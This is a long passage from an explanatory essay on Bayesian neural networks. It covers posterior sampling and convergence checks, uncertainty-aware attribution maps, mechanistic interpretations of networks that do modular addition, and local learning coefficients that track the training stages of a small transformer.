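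The swaps also apply to the ResNet, but the sign reversals don't, because it uses a different curve, swish. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying the weights into a unit by 4 and dividing the weights out of it by 4 leaves the function unchanged. These settings have different prior probabilities, though, because the prior gives higher probability to small weights.

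Finding duplicates of this kind is easier than finding duplicate programs. In the one-unit example, a reader can reverse the signs whenever a is negative, which turns both settings into (1, 1). In a larger layer, the reader could also sort the units by the size of their outgoing weights, but a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two similar units. Some duplicates also don't come from swaps or sign changes. If all the weights out of a unit are zero, for instance, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the function.

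### Chains that agree more in predictions than in weights

Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called R-hat to check whether their three chains had sampled the same distribution. R-hat compares the variance of a quantity across all the chains with its average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range, and a large value means they have stayed in different places. Researchers have often accepted values below 1.1.

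In the one-unit example, suppose that a stays near 1 in one long chain and near −1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. The variance within each chain is 0.01, and the estimate across both is 2.01. For two long chains, the study's formula is approximately

R-hat = 1.5 × (variance across chains / variance within chains) − 0.5

which gives about 301. But if b always has the same sign as a, both chains predict nearly the same outputs, and R-hat for the predictions is close to 1. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) calculates the statistic from test outputs for this reason, because swaps between units would make it far greater than 1 for the weights even after the sampler had settled.

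R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most weights also had small R-hat values, but enough had very large ones to show that the chains were sampling different regions. The small values are weak evidence that the chains agree about individual weights, because a weight that the data barely constrain can range almost as widely as the prior allows in every chain, which by itself keeps R-hat near 1.

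One chain's forecast and the combined forecast of the other two gave the same most likely class for 94% of the 10,000 clean test images and 86% of the corrupted ones. The two forecasts still disagreed on about 600 clean images after an enormous amount of computation.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) argue that R-hat can mislead for predictions as well as for weights. They ran up to 12 chains on small networks for regression tasks, such as predicting the strength of concrete. Some well-calibrated models had chains whose predictions differed substantially. They expect this when chains explore different solutions, and think a convergence test shouldn't penalise it. They recommend checking each chain separately, for example by splitting it into four parts and comparing the parts. They also note that statisticians now suggest a stricter R-hat threshold of 1.01.

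A separate check can show that a chain has settled, but not that it has found all the important solutions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out an undiscovered region containing most of the posterior probability. Their samples are the best available reference for these networks, but they are not guaranteed to match the posterior.

### Keeping the weights or only the functions

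If chains agree better on predictions than on weights, perhaps nobody needs to look at the weights. Sommer and colleagues report that some researchers, including Arbel and colleagues, suggest ignoring weight space completely, because people care about the function a network learns, not single weights among millions. A related proposal is to define the prior over functions instead of weights, since few people have beliefs about a particular weight before training.

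Sommer and colleagues find it unsatisfactory to run inference over weights and then ignore what happens to them. They add that putting a prior on complicated functions may be no easier than putting one on weights. Sampling weights is also still useful for simpler models whose parameters people can interpret, and there is no clear boundary between these and models that are too complex to interpret.

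In experiments on a seven-layer network, the weights in the first layer stayed in separate clusters, those in the middle layers moved freely, and those in the last layer were concentrated again. Looking only at predictions would not have revealed this pattern. It suggests that a sampler needs to start in several places to cover the distinct solutions in the early layers, but does not need a chain for each of the 10^200 or more symmetric copies.

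They therefore started each chain from a conventionally trained network. With ReLU units, chains started at random often got stuck almost immediately and predicted worse than linear regression. With trained starting points, every model beat linear regression, and the warm-up took 100 steps instead of 10,000.

Keeping the weights also lets a reader compute what each network predicts for a new photograph. No file can contain a function's output for every possible photograph, so a record without weights has to be a table of outputs for chosen inputs. For the 720 CIFAR-10 settings, 10,000 test images and ten classes, that table would hold 72 million numbers, about a third as many as the weight file. A reader could use it to compare the functions directly, without the problem of swapped units, but could not find out what they predict for photographs outside the table. Discarding the weights also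 discards the mechanism, which a reader needs in order to study an individual network with attribution maps or take it apart.

For forecasting, the weights matter only through the functions they compute. But weight space is worth studying to understand how the sampler works or how a network produces its answer. The dispute is partly about which of these aims should come first.

### Where the samples disagree

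The stored record is most informative about uncertainty. A reader can run all 720 networks on a photograph and see how their answers differ, which a single average forecast would not show.

Suppose the average forecast for a photograph is 50% cat and 50% dog. This could be because every network gives each animal 50%, or because half the networks are certain that it is a cat and the other half are certain that it is a dog. In the first case, the networks agree that the picture is ambiguous. In the second, they disagree about how to interpret it, and more training data might settle the question. The following measure separates the two cases:

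disagreement = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts

In the first case it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and in the second it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Weight symmetries don't affect it, because it depends only on outputs. A reader can calculate it for thousands of photographs and look at the ones with the highest scores.

For each of eight test images, Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that each of 100 sampled networks assigned to the correct class. This probability was always close to 1 for some images, but for others it varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across networks, so some networks were confidently right and others confidently wrong. The networks' averaged predictions were much better calibrated than those of individual networks.

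One row of the file is therefore a poor summary of the posterior. Sommer and colleagues compared single samples with the average over all the samples on their regression tasks. For concrete strength, one randomly chosen sample had an average error of 0.554, close to the 0.630 of linear regression, while the average over all the samples had an error of 0.258.

Low confidence can also help to identify unfamiliar pictures. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often predictions were more confident for a random CIFAR-10 test image than for a random image from another dataset. Guessing would score 50%. With CIFAR-100 as the other dataset, the posterior samples scored 85.7% and the ensemble of trained networks scored 85.3%. With photographs of house numbers, the posterior samples scored 88.1% and the ensemble 85.3%, but a specialised detection method scored 99.1%.

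These calculations show which pictures the networks answer differently, but not why. One network may rely on the background, for example, and another on the animal's ears. The file contains everything needed to compute both answers, but a reader would have to investigate the networks to find the reason for the difference.

### How approximations change the uncertainty

Most people who use Bayesian networks store something smaller than the samples from a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run. Mean-field variational inference, for example, only doubles the number of trained parameters (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). For the CIFAR-10 network, that is about 549,000 numbers, while the sampled record holds roughly 360 times as many.

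This file is a table of means and variances, but its values differ from those a reader might compute from the samples, because the method normally concentrates on one solution instead of averaging several. In the one-unit example, it would centre on (1, 1) or (−1, −1), not on (0, 0). Leaving out the other solutions does harm only if they make different predictions, which symmetric copies do not. Izmailov and colleagues found signs that many solutions do make different predictions. Three samples from one chain lay on what looked like three separate peaks in a cross-section of the posterior, which no single bell curve can represent.

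An ensemble, by contrast, contains several solutions but doesn't show how much probability each should have or how far the weights could vary around it. Training finds settings that fit well, whereas a posterior sample also includes the many more settings that fit slightly less well. According to *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), an ensemble validly approximates the posterior only in special cases.

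Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's forecasts with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on clean test images. The first column below is the share of images for which the two forecasts had the same most likely class. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. For example, a forecast of 60% cat and 40% dog differs by 0.2 from one of 80% cat and 20% dog.

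| Compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Same class | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Another of its own chains | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One conventionally trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Variational inference is explicitly Bayesian, yet it was further from the reference than the ensemble was, and both were more confident than the reference. If either method gives a confident forecast, a reader can't tell from its file whether the data justify the confidence or the approximation left out hypotheses with different forecasts. Both were better calibrated than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on this dataset, so someone who only needs reliable probabilities may prefer them, but their disagreements are poor evidence about what the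 true posterior contains.

### Cheaper and larger samples since 2021

Sampling has become much faster since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling that starts from a trained network takes about as long as the training did, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They list samples for networks with 11 million, 22 million and 73 million weights, and for 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a version of the language model Llama 3. The 11-million-weight network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for an ensemble. The Llama 3 samples detected unfamiliar inputs much better than an ordinarily trained version did, but predicted English text slightly less well.

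The two researchers advocate sampling, and several of their examples come from their own work. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that variational inference needed about a hundredth as many operations as sampling, even for networks with three layers of 50 units. Both results may be right, because that comparison used a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while the new samplers that need the least computation use small batches of data and start from trained networks. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes Markov chain Monte Carlo as scaling poorly to large models.

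Small batches also introduce error, because a slope estimated from a few images is noisy. Sommer, Diao and colleagues prove in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) that one promising sampler settles on the wrong distribution if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Their correction rescales the weights to even out the noise. On one test distribution with a known answer, it reduced the bias from 0.245 to 0.038. The same sampler without batch noise had a bias of 0.0001.

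The new records are also much larger. At four bytes a weight, one sample of the 218 million Llama 3 weights takes about 0.9 gigabytes, and a thousand take nearly a terabyte. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing most or all of them, since disk space is cheap. Running them all on each new input is a bigger burden than storing them, because it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one ordinary network.

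They therefore propose compressing a large set of samples into a smaller, more informative one. They note that the best selection depends on its purpose, and that an accurate average forecast may need fewer and different samples than an accurate estimate of a rare outcome. A set chosen only to reproduce the average could leave out the few networks that disagree with the rest, which are the ones a reader looking for unusual hypotheses would want.

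## Explaining sampled networks one at a time

When 720 sampled networks disagree about a photograph, their outputs don't show what each network relied on. Researchers can investigate this by explaining each network separately and then studying the explanations together. An explanation can be an attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that affected the prediction, or a description of the algorithm the network uses. Researchers can make attribution maps for almost any network, but they have recovered complete algorithms mainly from small ones.

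### Right answers for different reasons

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) explains a network that classifies disturbances in the electricity supply from ten cycles of mains voltage. To make a relevance map, the researchers replace one cycle with zeros and record how far the probability of the network's original answer falls. They repeat this at 73 positions, moving the gap an eighth of a cycle each time. A stretch of the recording gets high relevance if removing it causes a large fall.

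Each sampled network used weights drawn from a Laplace approximation around one trained network. Three of them correctly identified a recording that contained both flicker (a repeated fluctuation in voltage) and a sag (a temporary drop), with about equal confidence. But the maps explaining their answers differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had produced the answer. The sampled networks averaged 98.2% accuracy, the same as the original network, so their predictions gave little hint of this difference.

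### Summarizing a hundred maps

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which is to draw a network from the approximate posterior, compute its attribution map for one input, and repeat this about 100 times. This gives about 100 relevance values for each pixel. The paper's "intersection" map shows the 5th percentile of these values, so at least 95% of the networks give the pixel that much relevance or more. Its "union" map shows the 95th percentile, which is high if even about 5% of the networks give the pixel high relevance.

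Suppose 100 sampled networks all classify a photograph as a cat. The table shows how the summaries would treat four pixels.

| Pixel | Relevance in the 100 networks | Intersection | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.6 in all of them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whisker | 0.8 in 10, 0 in 90 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Ear | 0.8 in networks 1–50, 0 in the rest | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sofa | 0 in networks 1–50, 0.8 in the rest | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

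Swapping two hidden units doesn't change a network's map, so weight symmetries aren't a problem here. But summarizing each pixel separately loses information, as summarizing each weight separately did. The union map marks both the ear and the sofa, although no network uses both, and the average map would look the same if every network used both a little.

Grouping similar maps recovers some of what the summaries lose. Bykov and colleagues sorted the maps for a picture of trousers into seven clusters and displayed the average map of each. Chen and colleagues sorted 500 maps of one voltage recording into five clusters. Every network had classified the recording correctly, but in some clusters the relevance had shifted away from the disturbance. The clusters make the maps easier to browse, but Bykov and colleagues do not assume that they match separate peaks in the posterior.

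The average map has a precise meaning for some methods. If relevance is the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes), the average of the maps equals the map of the averaged output. A reader can therefore explain the averaged output without loading all the networks at once.

### What the maps revealed

In one photograph of a cat, the intersection map marked only the eyes and nose. The ordinary map covered nearly the whole cat but not its whiskers, and the union map added the whiskers.

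To measure how well the maps locate an object, Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on unrelated photographs, so only the digit could help a network classify the image. The ranking score below is the chance that a randomly chosen digit pixel has higher relevance than a randomly chosen background pixel. The other score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit. The ensemble consists of 100 separately trained networks.

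| Map | Ranking score, ensemble | Ranking score, Laplace | Share on digit, ensemble | Share on digit, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map covers more of the object, while positive relevance in an intersection map almost always lies on the object. The union and intersection ranking scores add up to about 1, and the average map does no better than chance. We would expect this if relevance varies far more between networks on the digit than on the background, in both directions. The union map may therefore pick out the digit largely because it highlights the pixels where relevance varies most between networks.

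The intersection map's share of 0.78 under the Laplace approximation also needs careful interpretation. Its standard deviation across images is 0.41, as it would be if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The remaining images probably scored 0 because no pixel in them had positive relevance in 95% of the networks.

The group also tested the method on tissue images from 200 lung cancer cases. The ranking score for expert-marked cancer cells rose from 0.61 at the 5th percentile to 0.72 at the 99th, while an ordinary map scored 0.65. The improvement is modest, since scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 0.17. A high percentile could still suit screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumour.

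The maps were most useful for confirming a known flaw. Earlier work had found that some image classifiers recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark, and that others associate Chinese-language watermarks with cartons and monitors. In Bykov and colleagues' experiments, at least 95% of the sampled networks gave the watermarks high relevance. A reader can therefore conclude that this high relevance was not peculiar to one network's map.

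The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on how the networks were sampled. For a pretrained ImageNet classifier, Bykov and colleagues used dropout, which produces each sample by switching off random units in a single trained network. These samples share most of their weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained networks. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the approximation to the posterior and that they did not fully evaluate the maps with human users.

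The same caution applies to the error bands that Chen and colleagues draw around a map. If a reader sorts the values from 100 sampled networks at one moment in the recording and takes the 5th and 95th, the value from another sampled network has a 90/101 chance, or about 89%, of falling between them. This probability applies only to networks drawn from the same Laplace approximation, which may omit solutions that the true posterior contains.

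### Pictures of what each network looks for

An attribution map covers a single input. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues instead study which features each sampled network associates with a whole class. They start with a random image and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's score for "farm". The resulting pictures contain recognisable things such as red barns, tractors, crop fields and animals, and the mixture varies from network to network.

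The researchers showed one photograph of a farm to ten sampled networks. Four classified it correctly, and six labelled it "barn" or "vegetable garden". The pictures for most of the six contained fur or farm animals, which the photograph lacked. When the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep from another photograph, all ten networks classified it correctly.

This is better evidence than the pictures alone, because the researchers changed the feature they thought was missing and the answers changed as predicted. However, the test cannot show that the other four networks ignored animals, since their answers were already right. Grinwald and colleagues report two similar examples.

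They also compared 100 networks from each of several approximations. A single bell curve around one solution produced two clusters of pictures, dropout produced five to seven, and a combination of ten bell curves produced about ten. A statement such as "a third of the posterior looks for tractors" could therefore reflect the choice of approximation more than the data. Across sets of networks sampled for this test, the diversity of the pictures had a correlation of 0.83 with the uncertainty of the forecasts, so the pictures at least track a difference that affects predictions.

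### Changing an input until the networks are sure

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán et al., 2021) explains a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty about an input by searching for a similar input that would make the network confident. The method minimizes the sum of the network's uncertainty about the new input and that input's distance from the original. It searches through a second network trained to generate realistic inputs, which prevents it from adding meaningless noise. For a digit that might be a 4 or a 9, for example, the method might close the gap at the top, which would show the reader that the gap caused the uncertainty.

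In a small study, Antorán and colleagues also tested whether this method helped people predict when the network would be uncertain. Participants saw pairs of examples and then made predictions about new cases. They were right about 82% of the time with pairs from this method, 62% with randomly chosen pairs, and 53% with pairs based on the network's local sensitivity to each input.

*Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) produces a map of the regions that cause the uncertainty, rather than a changed input. Both approaches explain the combined forecast, so a reader who wants to know which networks rely on the gap in the digit still has to examine each network individually.

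### Sensitivity and mechanism

Most attribution maps measure only how a network's output responds to changes in the input, not how the network works. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient everywhere, and their outputs fall by the same amount when part of an input is blanked out. Their maps are therefore identical, even if one network uses a rule and the other uses a stored table. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Bykov and colleagues mainly use, passes relevance backwards through the weights, but even this reduces in its simplest form to the input multiplied by the gradient.

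A map thus describes in detail how the network behaves near one input. That is enough to catch a classifier that relies on watermarks, because the reader can recognise a watermark and knows it shouldn't matter. But the map doesn't show what the network does between input and output. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal parts, and the best-known success is the analysis of a network that learned to add.

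### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After much more training, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

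The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, each step is about 3.19°, so 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. The angles add up to 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. To add angles, the network stores the sine and cosine of each and combines them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

along with the matching identity for the sine. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many steps round the circle each number advances. For every possible answer c, the network then computes a score proportional to

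cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With k = 1, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, so it would be hard to separate from the right answer, which would score 1. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that was off by one would score about −2.

Several tests support this account. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input, consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The weights that produce the final scores contain the same frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed one of the five frequencies, the network performed much worse, and when they removed the frequencies outside the five, it performed better. The removals were needed because a pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network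 doesn't use.

By applying the tests during training, the researchers also found that the algorithm grew gradually before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs, and that the network then discarded what it had memorized. In the online essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) points out that memorizing and calculating fit the training data equally well, so something other than fit must have favoured the algorithm. In a Bayesian version of the problem, the likelihoods would be nearly equal, and the odds would depend on the total prior probability of the weight settings that implement each solution.

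### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn to add in a different way. They call the method above the clock algorithm. A network that uses their "pizza" algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two positions instead of adding their angles. The horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

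(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network identifies the line, much as one might identify a slice of pizza, and reads off the answer.

If the two numbers sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. A pizza network's scores are weak for such pairs, so it needs circles with other frequencies to compensate. The clock algorithm does not have this weakness. To identify which algorithm a network uses, Zhong and colleagues checked for this weakness and tested whether both inputs influence the answer in the same way.

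Small changes to the architecture and training settings affected which algorithm a network learned, and some networks followed more complicated procedures. Clock and pizza networks can both answer every question correctly, so someone who grouped hypotheses by their answers would treat them as duplicates.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. They may be one algorithm at that level of description and two at a more detailed level, just as two sorting programs can share a strategy but differ line by line. A reader therefore has to choose a level of description before counting the algorithms in a posterior.

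### Asking what share of the networks multiply

Suppose someone draws 100 networks from a posterior for modular addition and tries to work out how each one adds. They might find that 62 use the clock algorithm, 27 use the pizza algorithm, 6 combine the two, and 5 use a method nobody can identify. These labels let a reader ask structural questions, as named parts did for the time-series programs.

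For example, the clock algorithm, unlike the pizza algorithm, has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs together. The estimated probability that a network multiplies in this way is (62 + 6)/100, or 68%. If all five unidentified networks also do so, it is 73%. Sampling only 100 networks adds an uncertainty of about five percentage points. A reader could also combine the labels with the forecasts to check whether the pizza networks give most of the low-confidence answers.

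Labeling errors also distort the observed share. If an automatic test misclassified 10% of the networks that multiply and 10% of those that don't, an observed share of 68% would imply a true share of (0.68 − 0.10)/0.80, or 72.5%. The time-series programs had no such error, because the name PER always meant the same formula.

The 100 networks must also be posterior samples. If they came from 100 ordinary training runs instead, the 68% would measure how often training leads to multiplication, which may differ from its posterior probability. Explaining each network also takes considerable work. Nanda and colleagues devoted a research project to understanding essentially one network design, so labelling large samples would require automation.

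### Turning networks into Python

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) automated the whole process for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. Its system, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that can do a task and rewrites the network's memory in simpler coordinates without changing its behaviour. It then looks for a grid that the memory values fall on and replaces the values with whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next state and output for each state and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as Python.

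When the task was to add two binary numbers, MIPS produced a short loop that captures the complete mechanism. One variable in it becomes 1 whenever at least two of three bits are 1: the two current digits and the variable's own previous value. The code calls this variable only b, so the reader has to work out that it is the carry, though a programmer will soon recognise it.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, to write programs for the same tasks, and it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Language models have since become much stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's systems. But a program extracted from a network is meant to describe how that network does the task, while one that a language model writes from examples explains only the task itself.

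Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) attempted a similar conversion for transformers in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They used a compiler to turn many programs into transformer weights, then trained another network to recover the programs from the weights. This network reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs behaved the same as the originals. Ordinary training doesn't arrange weights as tidily as the compiler does, so these results don't show that the method would work on learned weights.

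### Several explanations for one network

More than one program may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

They tried two common approaches. The first isolates a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour by itself, and then interprets it. They found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second approach starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that correspond to its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and the same algorithm could match it in different places.

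Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if a reader counts any output above 0.25 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The weights don't include a cut-off, so a reader has to choose one to describe the unit as a logic gate.

For structural queries, the 68% in the earlier example therefore depends on the labelling rules as well as on the posterior. Two careful teams could report different figures from the same 100 networks. They could avoid some confusion by publishing their criteria with the labels.

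Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it doesn't, as long as it predicts what the network will do and how interventions will change it. A hospital using the pneumonia model, for example, would mainly need to know how changing the asthma entry affects the forecast. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria, and the researchers suggest combining several kinds of evidence.

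Their networks and tasks were also tiny. A function with two binary inputs has only four cases, so many descriptions can fit it by accident. The account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 input pairs, specific frequencies and the effects of removing those frequencies, which rules out many more alternatives. But larger networks also have more parts that an explanation could use, so it isn't obvious that explanations become unique as models grow.

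### Do networks contain programs to find?

All this work would be more promising if most trained networks contained something like a program, and Furman argues that they do. He thinks deep learning works because training, like Solomonoff induction, searches for simple algorithms that explain the data, but does so by adjusting weights instead of listing programs. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Every network's layers already perform a sequence of operations, so he compares the architecture to a blank configurable chip and the trained weights to the circuit an engineer sets up on it.

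Besides modular addition, Furman relies on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. They traced a unit that responds to dogs' heads back to units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars draws on units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also reuses parts, so the same edge detectors help it recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

Furman's indirect argument starts from a result in approximation theory that the number of weights a network needs to approximate arbitrary smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Networks of practical size can classify photographs with about a million pixels, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman proposes that these functions are composed of simple steps. A network of moderate size can represent any logic circuit of moderate size. For some functions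 built up step by step, shallow networks need exponentially more weights than deep ones.

These results make the idea plausible, but they concern what networks can represent, not what training produces. As Furman acknowledges, they also don't establish that composition is the only structure that would work. The circuits in InceptionV1 are more direct evidence, though they cover only selected parts of one network.

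Most networks look disordered inside, but Furman thinks they may still run programs, because individual units may be the wrong level at which to look. In his thought experiment, neuroscientists study a game console's processor by measuring and disabling its transistors. A single transistor might help to calculate the score, draw a character and play a sound, so they would see no order even though the chip runs a program. If so, most networks have programs, as modular addition and InceptionV1 do, but theirs are harder to read.

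The reply is fair, because failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. But it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a readable circuit counts in the hypothesis's favour and an unreadable network counts only against the researchers' tools, no result from taking networks apart could refute it. Furman says that clean and complete results are very rare, and that interpretability research cannot yet settle whether they are exceptional or typical.

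He describes the essay as a snapshot of a hypothesis and identifies several gaps. Nobody has a precise definition of a program that applies to a trained network. Programs consist of separate pieces, while weights vary continuously, so it is unclear where one piece ends and the next begins. The training loss doesn't include program length, so the preference for simple programs would have to come from somewhere else. The hypothesis also needs an explanation of how small adjustments to weights so quickly reach solutions similar to those of Solomonoff induction, which has to search an enormous space of programs.

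If Furman is right, one could in principle convert a file of sampled weights into a posterior over programs. It would have fewer entries, because many weight settings would correspond to the same program. The programs might still be hard to read, because they could be long and written in what he calls an alien instruction set. As with Solomonoff's programs, a reader would also have to work out what their parts refer to.

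## The posterior around one trained language model

Nobody can sample the full posterior over a large language model's weights. Even the Llama 3 samples mentioned earlier covered only a small part of the model. Some researchers therefore start from one trained setting of the weights and sample only the settings near it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the result a "local Bayesian model" of the network.

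### Sampling close to the trained weights

Let w\* be the trained weights. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a text. The local posterior gives a setting w a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w\*|²).

If n is the number of training samples, exp(−n × loss) is the ordinary likelihood. The factor β tempers this likelihood. A β below 1 weakens the evidence as if there were fewer samples, so nβ acts as an effective sample size. The second term penalizes distance from the trained weights, w\*. It replaces the prior with a bell curve centred on w\*, and a larger γ makes the curve narrower.

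The effective sample size is often tiny. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used about 22 for a model trained on five billion tokens. At 22, raising the loss by 0.1 makes a setting of the weights about nine times less probable, ignoring the penalty. If every training token counted once, the same increase would make it e^500,000,000 times less probable. The local posterior is therefore far broader than the one an exact Bayesian learner would have after the same training. Researchers choose such small values partly because the sampler behaves better with them, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains.

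The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, one of the cheaper methods that Izmailov and colleagues tested on image classifiers. It starts at w\* and repeats the step

new w = w − (ε/2) × (nβ × slope of the loss + γ × (w − w\*)) + noise,

where ε is the step size and also the variance of the noise added to each weight. The slope term moves the weights towards a lower loss, the penalty pulls them back towards w\*, and the noise keeps them wandering.

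A posterior restricted to weights near w\* leaves out every other solution the model could have learned. It also leaves out most of the copies of w\* made by swapping units, because they usually lie far away. Continuous symmetries remain, because they can change the weights slightly without changing the function.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers often reduce the samples to one number, the local learning coefficient, written λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the usual estimator:

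estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*).

Suppose the effective sample size is 1,000, the loss at the trained weights is 3.00, and the average loss of the sampled weights is 3.05. The estimate is then 1,000 × (3.05 − 3.00) = 50.

An estimate of 50 is what 100 independent directions would give if the loss rose as the square of the distance along each, however many weights the model has. If a model has a single weight, and moving it a distance u from w\* raises the loss by au²/2, then the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβa), ignoring the penalty. The average rise in loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The steepness a cancels because a steeper loss keeps the samples closer to w\*. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing.

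The coefficient λ also describes how the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within δ of the trained loss shrinks, roughly like δ^λ, as δ gets smaller. With λ = 50, halving δ divides the volume by about 2^50, or about a quadrillion. In Bayesian learning, when two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower coefficient gains posterior probability as data accumulate.

### Stages in training a small language model

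Hoogland and colleagues tracked this number while a small transformer learned to predict text. The model had 3,355,016 weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers saved a snapshot of the model every 10 steps of a 50,000-step training run and used every tenth snapshot for most of their analysis. For each estimate they ran 20 chains of 200 steps. The estimates for the whole run took about 200 hours on one GPU, compared with about six hours to train the model.

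They smoothed the resulting curve and used its plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage, using measurements that don't involve the local posterior.

| Training steps | What the model learned | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Predictions come closest to the frequencies of token pairs near step 900 |
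| 900–6,500 | Token positions and common short sequences | Removing position information starts to raise the loss, and predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improve |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attend more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and predictions late in a text improve relative to early ones |
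| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change | – |

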